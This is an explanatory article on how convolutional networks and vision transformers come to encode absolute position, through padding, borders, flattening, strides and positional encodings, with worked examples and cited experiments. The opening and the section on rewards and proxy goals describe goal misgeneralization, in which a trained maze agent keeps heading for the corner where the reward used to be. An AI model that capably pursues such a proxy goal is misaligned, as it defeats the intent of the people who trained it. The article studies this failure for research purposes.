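# How neural networks encode absolute position, and how this lets them learn location-based proxy goals

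## What is absolute position, and why were convolutional networks thought not to know it?

Absolute position is where something lies relative to a fixed origin, such as the corner of an image or the start of a text. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on mazes in which the reward, a piece of cheese, was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the upper right corner.

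An agent can behave this way only if information about place reaches the part of the network that selects its actions. Convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, seemed unlikely to provide this information. Their central operation applies the same filters at every location, and a short argument shows that under ideal conditions the network's output cannot depend on where an object is. Real networks do not meet those conditions.

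### Convolution, pooling and flattening

A convolutional network (CNN) slides small grids of weights, called filters, over an image. At each location, it multiplies each weight in the filter by the pixel underneath and adds up the products. These sums, arranged like the image, form a feature map. Scardapane (2024), in *Alice's Adventures in a differentiable wonderland*, derives this design from a layer that connects every pixel of a 1024-by-1024 colour image to every value of an equally large output, which needs about 10¹³ weights. Limiting each output to a small patch of the image removes most of these weights, and using the same weights for every patch removes most of the rest. Reusing weights makes sense if an object, such as a horse, should be recognized the same way wherever it appears in the image.

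Suppose a filter with weights 1, 2, 1 slides along a strip of six pixels, all black (0) except for one bright pixel of value 3. When the filter is centred on the bright pixel, the weighted sum is 2 × 3 = 6. One step to either side it is 1 × 3 = 3, and everywhere else it is 0.

| | Input | Feature map | Maximum | Mean | Flattened, weights 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright pixel in cell 3 | 0 0 3 0 0 0 | 0 3 6 3 0 0 | 6 | 2 | 36 |
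| Bright pixel in cell 4 | 0 0 0 3 0 0 | 0 0 3 6 3 0 | 6 | 2 | 48 |

The filter extends past the input at either end of the strip. Zero padding fills the missing positions with zeros, which keeps the feature map as large as the input. A unit's receptive field is the region of the input that can affect it. This region is three pixels wide after one layer of this kind, five after two, and seven after three, so in a deep stack it can cover the whole image. Many networks also shrink their feature maps with max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window.

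A classifier has to turn its final feature maps into one answer. Global average pooling replaces each map with its mean over all locations. Flattening makes every cell a separate input to the next layer, with its own weight. The last column of the table shows the difference when the next layer gives cells 1 to 6 the weights 1 to 6. Moving the bright pixel by one cell raises the weighted sum from 36 to 48, while the mean stays at 2. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2020) notes that early image classifiers such as AlexNet (2012) and the VGG family ended in fully connected layers of this kind. Many later designs switched to global pooling, but game-playing agents were slower to do so. The Impala-CNN, a common choice for these agents, flattens its feature maps, which Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) sought to change in *Impoola*.

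### The idealised invariance argument

Let T stand for a shift of the input by some number of pixels. A function f is translation equivariant if

f(Tx) = T f(x),

so that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount and changes nothing else. It is translation invariant if

f(Tx) = f(x),

so that shifting the input leaves the output unchanged. The feature maps in the table are equivariant, and their maximum and mean are invariant. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) notes that signal-processing textbooks routinely write "shift-invariance" where they mean equivariance, which makes older texts easy to misread.

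Now imagine an image without edges, a line of pixels that runs on forever in both directions. The feature map at location t is

y(t) = Σⱼ w(j) x(t − j),

where the w(j) are the filter's weights. Shift the image by s pixels, so that the new image is x(t − s). The new feature map is Σⱼ w(j) x(t − s − j), which equals y(t − s): the old feature map, moved by s. An activation function that acts on each cell separately, for instance by setting negative values to zero, leaves this shift intact. So does every further convolution, because its input is a shifted copy of what it was before.

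Finally, global pooling takes the maximum or mean over all positions. The maximum of y(t − s) over all t equals the maximum of y(t) over all t, because both are taken over the same values. The same is true of the sum, and so of the mean, which on a finite map is the sum divided by a constant. The pooled result therefore doesn't depend on the shift s, and no later layer can recover it.

The network can still represent relative position. A filter wide enough to cover a red block and a green block can detect when the red one is to the left of the green one. The pooled output then shows that this arrangement occurs somewhere in the image, but not where.

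Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) report in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* that researchers regarded the classic CNN as "spatially-agnostic" for a related reason. A filter covers a small patch, and nothing in the patch shows where in the image it came from. But the formal argument for translation invariance requires an endless image, a filter that visits every pixel, and pooling over all locations at the end. Real images have borders, and Kayhan and van Gemert showed that networks can exploit them. Layers that skip pixels lose exact equivariance, and flattening removes the invariance altogether. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues, 2026) still describes CNNs as "widely assumed to be translation-invariant", and traces much of their actual sensitivity to flattened layers.

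### Attention and order

A transformer works on a list of tokens: pieces of words in a language model, square patches of the picture in a vision transformer. Each token enters as a vector. From every vector an attention layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v by multiplying it with three learned matrices. The output for token i is a weighted average of all the values,

yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, with aᵢⱼ proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d),

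where d is the length of the key vectors and the weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1 over all j. A token thus draws most on those tokens whose keys match its query.

The places i and j serve only as labels here. The weight between "dog" and "bites" depends on the vectors for the two words and not on where they stand, and a sum has no order. The sentences "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" therefore give the word "dog" exactly the same output. In general, if P is a matrix that reorders the tokens in X,

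SelfAttention(PX) = P · SelfAttention(X).

*Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) concludes that attention by itself is a function of a set, not a sequence. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) extends this result by induction to a whole transformer without a positional signal. Such a network processes an image as a "bag of pixels", in the words of *Group Equivariant Stand-Alone Self-Attention For Vision* (2020). It loses both absolute position and the relative arrangement of things, whereas a convolution without borders loses only absolute position.

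Designers therefore supply order through a positional encoding, such as a vector for each position that the network adds to the token there. A causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, also makes attention sensitive to order. For example, "dog" can attend only to itself in "dog bites man", but to all three words in "man bites dog". *Transformer Dissection* (2019) proved that attention with such a mask is not equivariant to reordering.

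### Rewards, shortcuts and proxy goals

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after its actions. Its policy assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. In the systems discussed here, a neural network computes these probabilities. Training adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward the agent can expect, usually with later rewards counting for less.

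If the cheese lies in the upper right corner of every training maze, "go to the cheese" and "go to the upper right corner" earn the same reward, so the reward gives no basis for preferring the first rule. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data by using a feature that merely accompanies the intended one. A location shortcut uses position to predict an answer or an action that should depend on content. Using location is not always a mistake. Kayhan and van Gemert point out that photographers tend to put the sky at the top of a picture and sofas near the bottom, so height in the image helps tell them apart.

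A proxy goal is one that coincided with the intended goal in training and that the agent pursues instead. Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward. They contrast this with a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or flails. They also distinguish location proxies, such as "go to the upper right corner", from directional ones, such as "move right". An agent learned to move right in another of their games, and doing so requires no information about its position in the level.

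The problem can also arise without reward. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, and usually learns by imitating demonstrations. If a bottle stands in the same spot in every demonstration, reaching for the bottle and reaching for that spot are the same movement.

### Frames of reference

Absolute position is always measured from an origin, and the origin that matters differs between systems. In image classification, position is measured within the picture, from an origin at one corner. The sky's location near the top edge is an absolute position in this sense.

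A position in a game level, such as the upper right corner of a maze, corresponds to a fixed position in the image when the screen shows the whole level at a fixed scale. Other games keep the agent in the middle of the screen and scroll the level past it. A pixel's coordinates then give its position relative to the agent, but little information about where anything is in the level. Trumpp and colleagues found that replacing flattening with global average pooling helped most in games without such agent-centred views, which suggests that sensitivity to image position is harmful mainly in those games. An agent may also infer its place in the level from what it sees. Langosco and colleagues mention a game in which every level ends at a tall wall; an agent could head for the wall without any information about coordinates.

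Robots add a coordinate frame that the images don't show, centered on the robot's base. Datasets usually record a robot's movements in this base frame, as *Grounding Actions in Camera Space* (2025) explains, while the images are taken from wherever the camera is. According to *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026), standard VLAs receive the position of the robot's hand in the base frame and predict the hand's next movement in that frame too. If the camera moves, a bottle appears at different pixels, although the correct movement stays the same.

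In text, a token's absolute position is its index, counted from the beginning. Adding a ten-token sentence at the start raises the index of every later token by ten but does not change the distances between them.

A network can encode position in one of these frames but not in another. For example, a policy with a scrolling view may have precise image coordinates for every enemy on the screen but no information about how far it has progressed through the level.

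### Encoding a location, using it and pursuing it

There are three separate claims here, each with different evidence: that a network's activations encode position, that its output depends on that information, and that an agent pursues a place as a goal.

To find out what a network encodes, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts some quantity from another network's frozen activations. In its simplest form, a probe computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h holds the activations, W and b are learned, and g turns the result into a prediction. In 2020, Islam and colleagues used a small convolutional module as a probe. It could predict maps of the image coordinates from the activations of standard image classifiers, but not from raw pixels. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that it may be left over from earlier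 processing, with nothing downstream depending on it.

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a vision transformer that counts objects and found that the activations from which probes could read the count were not always the ones that affected the model's answer. In the final layers, probes read the count with over 90% accuracy from the patches containing objects, but replacing those patches' activations with ones from another image did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on the same patches, yet replacing their activations could change the answer.

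*Decodable Is Not Grounded* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a starker mismatch in a model that answers questions about images. When the model was asked whether one object was above or below another, a probe recovered the correct answer from its activations 94% of the time. The model itself was right 59% of the time with the image and 60% with a grey blank in its place, so the image was not contributing. The probe had picked up the model's habit of answering "above". On questions about front and back, the model scored 31% with the image and 45% without it, so there the image made its answers worse.

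Showing that a network uses location therefore requires an intervention. Kayhan and van Gemert trained a small CNN to tell whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one, always placing one class near the top of the image and the other near the bottom. The network scored 99.8% on test images with the same arrangement. When they swapped the two classes' heights but kept the left-right order of the colours, it scored 8.4%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because it had relied largely on height, which was irrelevant to the task.

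A network can encode the right location and still act on the wrong one. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the object named in a robot's instruction. In the vision-language-action model π0.5, attention from the object's name followed the object to its new place, but the gripper closed on it in only 42 of 200 simulated episodes and usually went to where the object had been in training.

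That arm might be pursuing a place or replaying a familiar movement. An agent pursuing a place should be able to reach it from new starting points and around new obstacles. Langosco and colleagues calculated whether an agent seeking some square or a fixed rule mapping situations to actions was more likely to produce a given path. In a small grid world, a path to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while a memorised route that failed from a new starting point scored 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, where researchers have to judge from behaviour, which can be mixed. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found that the maze agent headed for the corner in some mazes and for the cheese in others.

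Even clear evidence that the maze agent pursues a corner does not show how its policy gets information about position. The agent could find the corner using the borders of the image, the separate weights of a flattened layer, or the visible walls of the maze.

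## How do padding, borders and flattening tell a convolutional network where it is?

Padding surrounds an image with zeros that are unrelated to its content, so a filter gives a different result at the edge than in the middle, even where the picture looks the same. In a single layer this affects only the outermost cells, but each further layer spreads the difference inward. Flattening provides position more directly and doesn't need a border.

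### A border's effect on a uniform strip

In a strip of seven pixels that all have value 1, the values don't distinguish one pixel from another. A filter with weights 1, 1, 1 gives 3 at the inner pixels, where it adds three ones, but 2 at either end, where one weight falls on the zero padding. In the table, further layers apply the same filter to the previous layer's output, again padded with zeros.

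| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 | Cell 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Layer 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Layer 3 | 13 | 22 | 26 | 27 | 26 | 22 | 13 |

On an endless strip of ones, the three layers would give 3, 9 and 27 in every cell. Here the first layer's output differs from that in one cell at each end, the second's in two and the third's in three, so only the middle cell is unchanged. A fourth layer would give the middle cell 79 instead of 81. The border's effect moves inward one cell per layer, and a cell's value comes to depend on its distance from the nearest end.

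Without padding, the same three layers would give five 3s, then three 9s, then a single 27, so no cell's value would indicate how close it is to the border. Padding that repeats the last pixel, mirrors the image or wraps around to the opposite side would also leave this strip uniform.

Cells 1 and 7 have equal values in every row of the table because the filter is symmetric, so reversing the strip reverses the output. Reversing a uniform strip leaves it unchanged, so its output must also stay the same when reversed. The same is true of any stack of symmetric filters of this kind, with or without activation functions between them. Such a network can represent how far a cell is from the nearest end, but not which end that is.

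An asymmetric filter removes this ambiguity. With weights 1, 1, 0, it adds each cell to its left neighbour. The first layer gives 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, because only cell 1 has padding to its left. The third layer gives 1, 4, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, and the sixth gives 1, 7, 22, 42, 57, 63, 64. Every cell now has its own value, and the values rise from left to right like a coordinate. Ordinary training doesn't force filters to be symmetric. A second channel can run the same computation from top to bottom.

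Padding can reveal position even in a black image, where the pixels have the value 0, just like the padding. This is because a convolutional layer usually adds a constant, called a bias, to each of its sums. A bias of 1 turns a black strip into a strip of ones, and the next layer surrounds those ones with zeros, so the table applies from that layer on.

### How often each pixel meets the filter

The table follows the border's effect on the cells of a feature map. Kayhan and van Gemert started from the input instead and counted how many times a layer uses each pixel. For a filter of width 2k + 1, the count for the pixel at position a is

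C(a) = Σᵢ Σⱼ [i = a − j], with j running from −k to k,

where i runs over all positions at which the layer centres its filter, and the square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. On an endless image, every pixel has a count of 2k + 1. On an image of n pixels, the count depends on where the layer places the filter.

Valid convolution uses no padding and places the filter only where it fits inside the image, so its centre i runs from k + 1 to n − k. Same convolution centres the filter on every pixel, from 1 to n, and needs k padded cells at each end. Full convolution places the filter everywhere it overlaps the image, from 1 − k to n + k, and needs 2k padded cells at each end. For seven pixels and a filter of width three, the counts are as follows.

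| Type | Size of output | Count for pixels 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 5 cells | 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1 |
| Same | 7 cells | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 |
| Full | 9 cells | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |

For same convolution, in general, C(a) is a + k for the first k pixels, n − a + k + 1 for the last k, and 2k + 1 in between. For valid convolution, the count falls further below 2k + 1, and does so over 2k pixels at each end, where it is a on the left and n − a + 1 on the right.

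When fewer filter positions cover a pixel near the border than one in the center, some of the filter's weights are never applied to the border pixel, and a network can use this to detect location. Consider a filter that copies each pixel into the cell to its left. If the only bright pixel is in cell 7, its copy lands in cell 6. If the bright pixel is in cell 1, its copy would land in cell 0, which is outside the map, so the map stays empty. Global max pooling then gives 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The pooled value therefore depends on which end the pixel was at, even though pooling ignores location within the map.

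Kayhan and van Gemert showed the same effect in two dimensions. They put an identical image patch in either the top-left or the bottom-right corner of an image and trained a network to tell the two cases apart. The network had one layer with a single 5-by-5 filter, zero padding, an activation function and global max pooling. It classified the location perfectly, whereas a translation-invariant network would have done no better than chance.

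The counts for valid convolution are compatible with the earlier example, in which an unpadded layer left no trace of the border. Without padding, no single cell marks the border, but an object at the edge still activates fewer cells than one in the middle, so the pooled result can depend on where the object is. In Kayhan and van Gemert's test with red and green blocks, the unpadded network relied on height even more than the padded one. Full convolution uses all pixels equally often, but its map of the uniform strip is 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, so the border remains visible in individual cells.

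### How far the effect reaches

A patch in the corner of an image touches the edge, which makes its location easy to detect. To find out how far inward this effect extends, Kayhan and van Gemert shrank 3,000 ImageNet photographs to 56 by 56 pixels and placed each one in the top left and in the bottom right corner of a black square of 112 by 112 pixels. To vary the distance between the patches and the edge of the image, they surrounded the square with a black border of 0, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 pixels on every side.

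The experiment compared BagNet-33, which has a receptive field of only 33 by 33 pixels, with ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which have much larger ones. Each network came in three versions. The first had random, frozen convolutional weights, to test what the architecture provides on its own. The second had frozen weights from training on ImageNet, to test what an ordinary image classifier has learned about location. The third was trained from scratch on the location task, to test how much location information a network can extract when the task requires it.

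All nine combinations of network and weights could classify location when the patches were near the border. BagNet failed when they were far from it, as expected from its small receptive field. Networks with random weights succeeded only relatively close to the border, those with ImageNet weights succeeded further away, and those trained from scratch succeeded furthest away. ResNet-18 could still classify location with a border of 128 pixels. Every pixel in a standard 224-by-224 image is within 112 pixels of an edge, so border effects can reach the whole image.

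The success of the ImageNet weights is more informative about ordinary classifiers. Those filters had not been trained to predict location, yet they carried the border's effect further inward than random filters did. The test required training a new classifier on top of them, so it shows that location information was available, not that the original network had used it to classify objects.

Small shifts can also change the predictions of networks trained only to recognise objects. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) describes a network with two zero-padded convolutional layers and global average pooling, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Its predicted class stayed the same in 85% of tests that moved an image by one pixel. Most failures occurred with diagonal shifts, and the paper attributes them to padding and stride, the number of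 pixels a filter moves at each step. Stride cannot be the cause, because both layers moved their filters one pixel at a time. The effect may have come partly from changes to the images themselves, since each shift pushed a row or column of pixels out of view and brought in a black one.

### Reading position from frozen networks

In 2020, Islam and colleagues probed VGG16 and ResNet-152, both trained only to name objects. They removed each network's final pooling and classification layers and froze the rest. They then took feature maps from five depths of each network, resized them to 28 by 28 cells and stacked them. The probe was a single unpadded 3-by-3 convolution over this stack.

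The probe was trained to produce the same target picture from the features of each of 10,533 photographs. One such target was a ramp that gets steadily brighter from left to right. Because the target didn't depend on the photograph, the features at each location had to reveal where that location was. As a control, the same probe was trained to produce the target from raw pixels. The scores below are rank correlations between the probe's output and the target on a separate set of natural images. A score of 1 means the probe put all locations in the right order, and 0 means no relation.

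| Target | Raw pixels | VGG16 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal ramp | .012 | .742 | .933 |
| Vertical ramp | .131 | .816 | .951 |
| Bright spot in the centre | −.001 | .814 | .936 |

The control may have scored slightly higher on the vertical ramp because the top of a photograph often shows sky. Such regularities cannot explain the main result, because the probe also worked on blank images. On an all-white image, the horizontal scores were .873 for VGG16 and .994 for ResNet-152, compared with 0 for raw pixels.

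Position was also easier to read from deeper layers, as one would expect if information about it spreads inward from the border. When the probe had access to only one of VGG16's five blocks, its scores on the horizontal ramp were .101, .344, .472, .610 and .657, from the first block to the last. Deeper blocks have more channels, which could explain part of the increase, but the score also rose between the last two blocks, which have the same number of channels.

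To test whether padding was the source of the position information, Islam and colleagues removed it from VGG16 and kept the trained weights. The horizontal score fell from .742 to .381, and the score for the central spot fell from .814 to .359. They also added padding to the probe when it was applied to raw pixels. One row of zeros raised its horizontal score from .012 to .274, and two rows raised it to .397. The main experiment used an unpadded probe because a padded one can produce position information by itself.

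The remaining .381 is hard to interpret. *How Can CNNs Use Image Position for Segmentation?* (2020) points out that removing the padding from a network like VGG16 also greatly reduces the resolution of its deeper maps. The trained weights then operate under conditions they were not trained for. Resizing the maps afterwards can introduce a new cue, because it misaligns features by different amounts in different places. In *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), Islam, Kowal and colleagues considered it plausible that a network could read position from this misalignment.

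The 2021 study avoided the mismatch between weights and padding by training a small five-layer VGG network separately for each type of padding. On the horizontal ramp, the probe scored .406 with zero padding, .296 with circular padding, .218 when the padding repeated the edge pixels, .212 when it mirrored the image, and .204 with no padding. Circular padding came second even though it lets the filters cover every pixel equally often. Islam and colleagues suggest that it creates a visible seam, because the pixels at the left and right edges of a photograph rarely match, whereas repeated or mirrored pixels change less abruptly at the border.

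An image's own background can also act as a border. In the same study, networks learned to classify a CIFAR-10 photograph placed somewhere on a canvas up to 13 times as wide. On the largest white canvas, accuracy was 79.7% with zero padding and 24.9% without it. On a black canvas, accuracy was 81.7% with padding and 78.8% without it, so padding made little difference. Islam and colleagues explain that black pixels surround the photograph much as zero padding would. These accuracies measure how well the networks recognized the object, not how well they located it, so the experiment gives only indirect evidence about position.

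### What a probe's score can and cannot show

The probe's high scores on blank images are good evidence that padded networks encode position. The size of a score is much less informative because it depends partly on the probe. Using the same frozen VGG16 features, Islam and colleagues (2020) obtained scores for the horizontal ramp of .542 with a 1-by-1 filter and .828 with a 7-by-7 filter. A larger filter can combine clues from neighbouring cells, so a low score may mean only that the probe was too simple.

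Lin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features*, found a further problem when they repeated the measurement on five VGG-19 networks for each type of padding. With zero padding, the average score was .518 before training and .142 after, with standard deviations of .121 and .139. Taken at face value, these averages would mean that training erased most of the position information. Among trained networks, the scores differed less between padding types than between runs. Networks without padding averaged .001, but with a standard deviation of .220, so a single run could suggest position information without any padding to supply it.

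The untrained networks behaved much like the uniform strip. Zero padding gave .518 and every other type of padding gave about 0, so before training, only zeros mark the border.

Lin and colleagues then measured the border's effect without a probe. They took crops from 480 large satellite images and ran each crop through a network twice, once with its true surroundings and once with artificial padding. The average absolute difference between the two resulting features shows how strongly the padding affects each location. In VGG-19, the ratio of this difference to the ordinary variation in the features rose during training from 0.07 to 1.23 with zero padding and from 0.00 to 1.20 with mirrored pixels. The ratio reached 1.24 even when the padding was random values. Most of the increase came in the first ten passes through the training data.

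They conclude that networks build up this pattern because it helps them learn, but the measurements support only the weaker claim that trained filters respond strongly to artificial edges of almost any kind. An average of absolute differences stays above zero even if the differences change sign from image to image, and differences that did so would not form a fixed code for position. Still, the result makes it doubtful that replacing zeros with another type of padding is enough to stop a trained network from detecting the border.

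A probe also cannot show whether a network uses position. VGG networks that Islam and colleagues trained to outline objects scored .982 on the horizontal ramp, compared with .742 for one trained to classify images, so position seems easier to read when the training task depends on it. Yet *How Can CNNs Use Image Position for Segmentation?* reports that a U-net, a common network for outlining objects, relied little on position when the images were not degraded.

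Position information leaked by padding can be useful, as a recent drone planner suggests. *Some Modifications to Our End-to-End UAV Planner* (2026) describes a convolutional network that plans flight paths, where different parts of the camera image correspond to different directions of flight. The designers had encoded these directions explicitly by expressing each cell's input and output in that cell's own frame. When they removed this transformation, performance did not drop noticeably. They think this is because zero padding already gave the network a positional encoding, but they did not confirm it by removing the padding as well.

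### How position survives global pooling

Global average pooling removes position only if moving an object shifts the feature maps without otherwise changing them. Suppose one channel responds to a horse only near the left border and another only near the right. Averaging discards the location within each map, but later layers can still use the two averages to determine which border the horse is near.

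Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*. They placed a CIFAR-10 photograph in one cell of a black grid, and a network had to report which cell it was in. The first version, GAPNet, was a ResNet-18 that ended in one channel per grid cell and used the average of each channel directly as the score for that cell. The second version, PermuteNet, randomly shuffled the channel averages before passing them to a final layer. The shuffle kept the values but removed the information about which channel each one came from.

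| Grid | Guessing | GAPNet, location | PermuteNet, location | GAPNet, object | PermuteNet, object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 11.1% | 100% | 78.8% | 82.6% | 73.6% |
| 5 × 5 | 4.0% | 100% | 37.8% | 82.4% | 72.2% |
| 7 × 7 | 2.0% | 100% | 21.4% | 82.1% | 69.9% |

GAPNet found the location every time, whether the padding was zeros, mirrored values or repeated values. PermuteNet did much worse, especially on larger grids, though better than chance. Some location information must therefore remain in the values regardless of their order, perhaps in their overall size. When the task was to name the object instead, shuffling lowered accuracy by only 9 to 12 percentage points.

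Islam and colleagues conclude that position depends on the order of the channels and that object identity largely does not. The evidence about object identity is weaker, because PermuteNet was trained with its channels shuffled, which forced it to represent objects in a way that survives shuffling. An ordinary classifier is trained without the shuffle, so its representation of objects may depend more on channel order.

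Because GAPNet had been trained to report locations, the researchers also tested a ResNet-18 that had learned to classify ImageNet photographs. They froze the network and trained only a small readout, which ended in global average pooling. This readout could still recover the photograph's location on the grid, but a readout with shuffled channels could not.

They also tested whether DeepLabv3, a network that labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on, used such channels. To find position channels, they mirrored each test image and ranked the network's 2,048 channels by how much their averages changed. They then set the highest-ranked channels to zero. Removing the top 500 lowered the standard measure of overlap between predicted and true regions from 74.0% to 64.7%, while removing 500 random channels lowered it only to 70.5%. When they removed 100 channels, the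 overlap fell to 71.9% for the top-ranked channels and 73.4% for random ones.

Mirroring an image reverses each object's shape as well as changing its location, and some filters respond to shapes facing one way. To account for this, the researchers repeated the ranking with mirrored filters and saw a similar pattern. They also searched for channels that respond to pedestrians in the left half of the image. Switching these off hurt performance in the left half more than switching off the channels for the right half did. This makes it more likely that the channels encode location and are not just the most important ones overall.

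A network may nevertheless not use the position information available to it. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network with zero padding, two convolutional layers and global max pooling that learned to distinguish plus signs from circles in images of 16 by 16 pixels. Every training shape was near the centre, but the network was still 100% correct when the shapes appeared in the corners. The book explains that global max pooling makes the decision depend on which filters responded and not on where. But Kayhan and van Gemert's corner classifier had the same kind of pooling and padding and learned to report location perfectly. In the book's training data, both shapes appeared in the same region, so location didn't help tell them apart, whereas in the corner experiment location was the only difference between the classes.

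### Flattening gives each location its own weights

Flattening makes position available even if the feature maps contain no trace of a border. Let y_c(t) be the activation of channel c in cell t. A layer that follows flattening computes scores of the form

s = Σ_c Σ_t w_c(t) y_c(t),

with a separate weight w_c(t) for every cell of every channel. Global average pooling followed by the same kind of layer is a special case, in which all cells of a channel must share one weight. Without that restriction, nothing in the layer ties the response at one location to the response at another.

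The earlier strip with one bright pixel shows how easily such a layer can compute a coordinate. The weights 1 to 6 gave scores of 36 and 48 for a pixel in cells 3 and 4. A second output with all weights equal to 1 gives 12 in both cases, so dividing the first score by the second yields the exact positions, 3 and 4. The convolution behaved ideally in this example, so all the information about location came from the weights of the last layer.

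The same formula shows what happens when an object always appears in one place. Training changes each weight in proportion to

∂L/∂w_c(t) = (∂L/∂s) · y_c(t),

where L is the error that training tries to reduce. If a channel that detects the object is silent in some cell throughout training, y_c(t) is always 0 there, and the error never changes that cell's weight. The convolutional layers may detect the object perfectly well in a new location, but the weights that receive this signal still have their random starting values, or values that have shrunk towards zero if training penalises large weights. In a pooled network, the shared weight applies in the new location too.

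In 2026, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues measured the effect of flattening. They tested versions of VGG-16 on photographs from 160 ImageNet categories, shifting the images by up to 50 pixels in each direction. To avoid black borders, they tiled each picture into a larger mosaic and cut out a shifted window. The standard version, which flattens its last feature maps, lost an average of 9 percentage points of accuracy compared with centred images. A version that replaced this part with global average pooling lost 6, and one that combined pooled features from several depths lost 5. A version that added similar connections from several depths but kept the flattening also lost 9.

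This comparison suggests that flattening causes a substantial part of the networks' sensitivity to position, but not all of it. The pooled networks still lost more than half as much accuracy as the flattened ones. The mosaic may have caused some of that loss, because it can cut an object in two and move part of it to the opposite side of the picture. The rest may come from the border effects described above and from layers that skip cells.

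### What skipped cells add

Many networks shrink their feature maps with layers that compute only every second cell, which is called a stride of 2. If such a layer keeps cells 1, 3 and 5 of the six-cell feature map, its output depends on how the object lines up with those cells.

| Bright pixel | Full feature map | Cells 1, 3 and 5 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 3 | 0 3 6 3 0 0 | 0 6 0 | 6 |
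| Cell 4 | 0 0 3 6 3 0 | 0 3 3 | 3 |
| Cell 5 | 0 0 0 3 6 3 | 0 0 6 | 6 |

Moving the pixel by one cell changes the maximum from 6 to 3, and moving it by two restores it. With a single layer, the maximum therefore depends on whether the pixel is in an odd or an even cell, but not otherwise on its position along the strip. Stacking such layers makes the pattern repeat over longer distances, every 4 pixels after two layers and every 32 after five.

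Alabau-Bosque and colleagues tested small networks that recognised handwritten digits, using pooling windows two, three or four cells wide. Accuracy rose and fell as the images shifted, peaking whenever the shift was a whole multiple of the window's width. Global average pooling did not remove the effect, because the skipped cells had already changed the values being averaged.

A stride greater than 1 can also leave the padding on one side unused. On a strip of eight ones, the symmetric filter 1, 1, 1 with zero padding and a stride of 2 is centred on cells 1, 3, 5 and 7, so it never reaches the padding on the right and gives 2, 3, 3, 3. With a stride of 2, then, even symmetric filters can produce different values at the left and right ends of a uniform image. Lin and colleagues describe this one-sided padding in networks such as ResNet-50, where it moves the centre of the feature maps slightly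 off the centre of the image.

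## How does absolute position get into the features of vision transformers?

A vision transformer gets position from its positional encoding. Absolute encodings give each patch its position in the image. Relative encodings give only the offset or distance between two patches, but a network can compute absolute position from offsets by using the edges of the image. DINOv3, which has a relative encoding, shows stronger positional effects than its predecessor DINOv2, which has an absolute one.

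### Patches and their encodings

A common vision transformer, ViT-B/16, cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of patches. It turns each of the 196 patches into a vector and adds a class token, an extra vector that doesn't represent any patch and often serves as a summary of the image for classification. Some models also add other extra vectors, called registers.

A learned absolute encoding adds a trained vector pᵢ to the patch at position i, once, before the first layer:

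zᵢ = xᵢ + pᵢ.

Rotary encoding (RoPE) leaves the patch vectors alone. In every attention layer, it splits the queries and keys into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the patch's row or column. If R(α) is a rotation by the angle α, the score between patches i and j along one axis is

(R(θi) qᵢ) · (R(θj) kⱼ) = qᵢ · R(θ(j − i)) kⱼ.

*Geometry without Position?* (2026) explains that the two rotations partly cancel, leaving only the difference j − i. The values that attention averages are not rotated.

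ALiBi, short for "attention with linear biases", subtracts a penalty that grows with distance:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d − m D(i, j),

where D(i, j) is the distance between the patches and m sets how steep the penalty is.

For example, two patches with the same content start in columns 1 and 3, and both then move one column to the right. In the table, the content is the number 5, the learned vector for column c is c/10, RoPE rotates by 30° per column, the unrotated query and key are both (1, 0), and m is 1.

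| Encoding | Columns 1 and 3 | Columns 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | patches become 5.1 and 5.3 | patches become 5.2 and 5.4 |
| RoPE | angles 30° and 90°, score cos 60° = 0.5 | angles 60° and 120°, score cos 60° = 0.5 |
| ALiBi | score lowered by 2 | score lowered by 2 |

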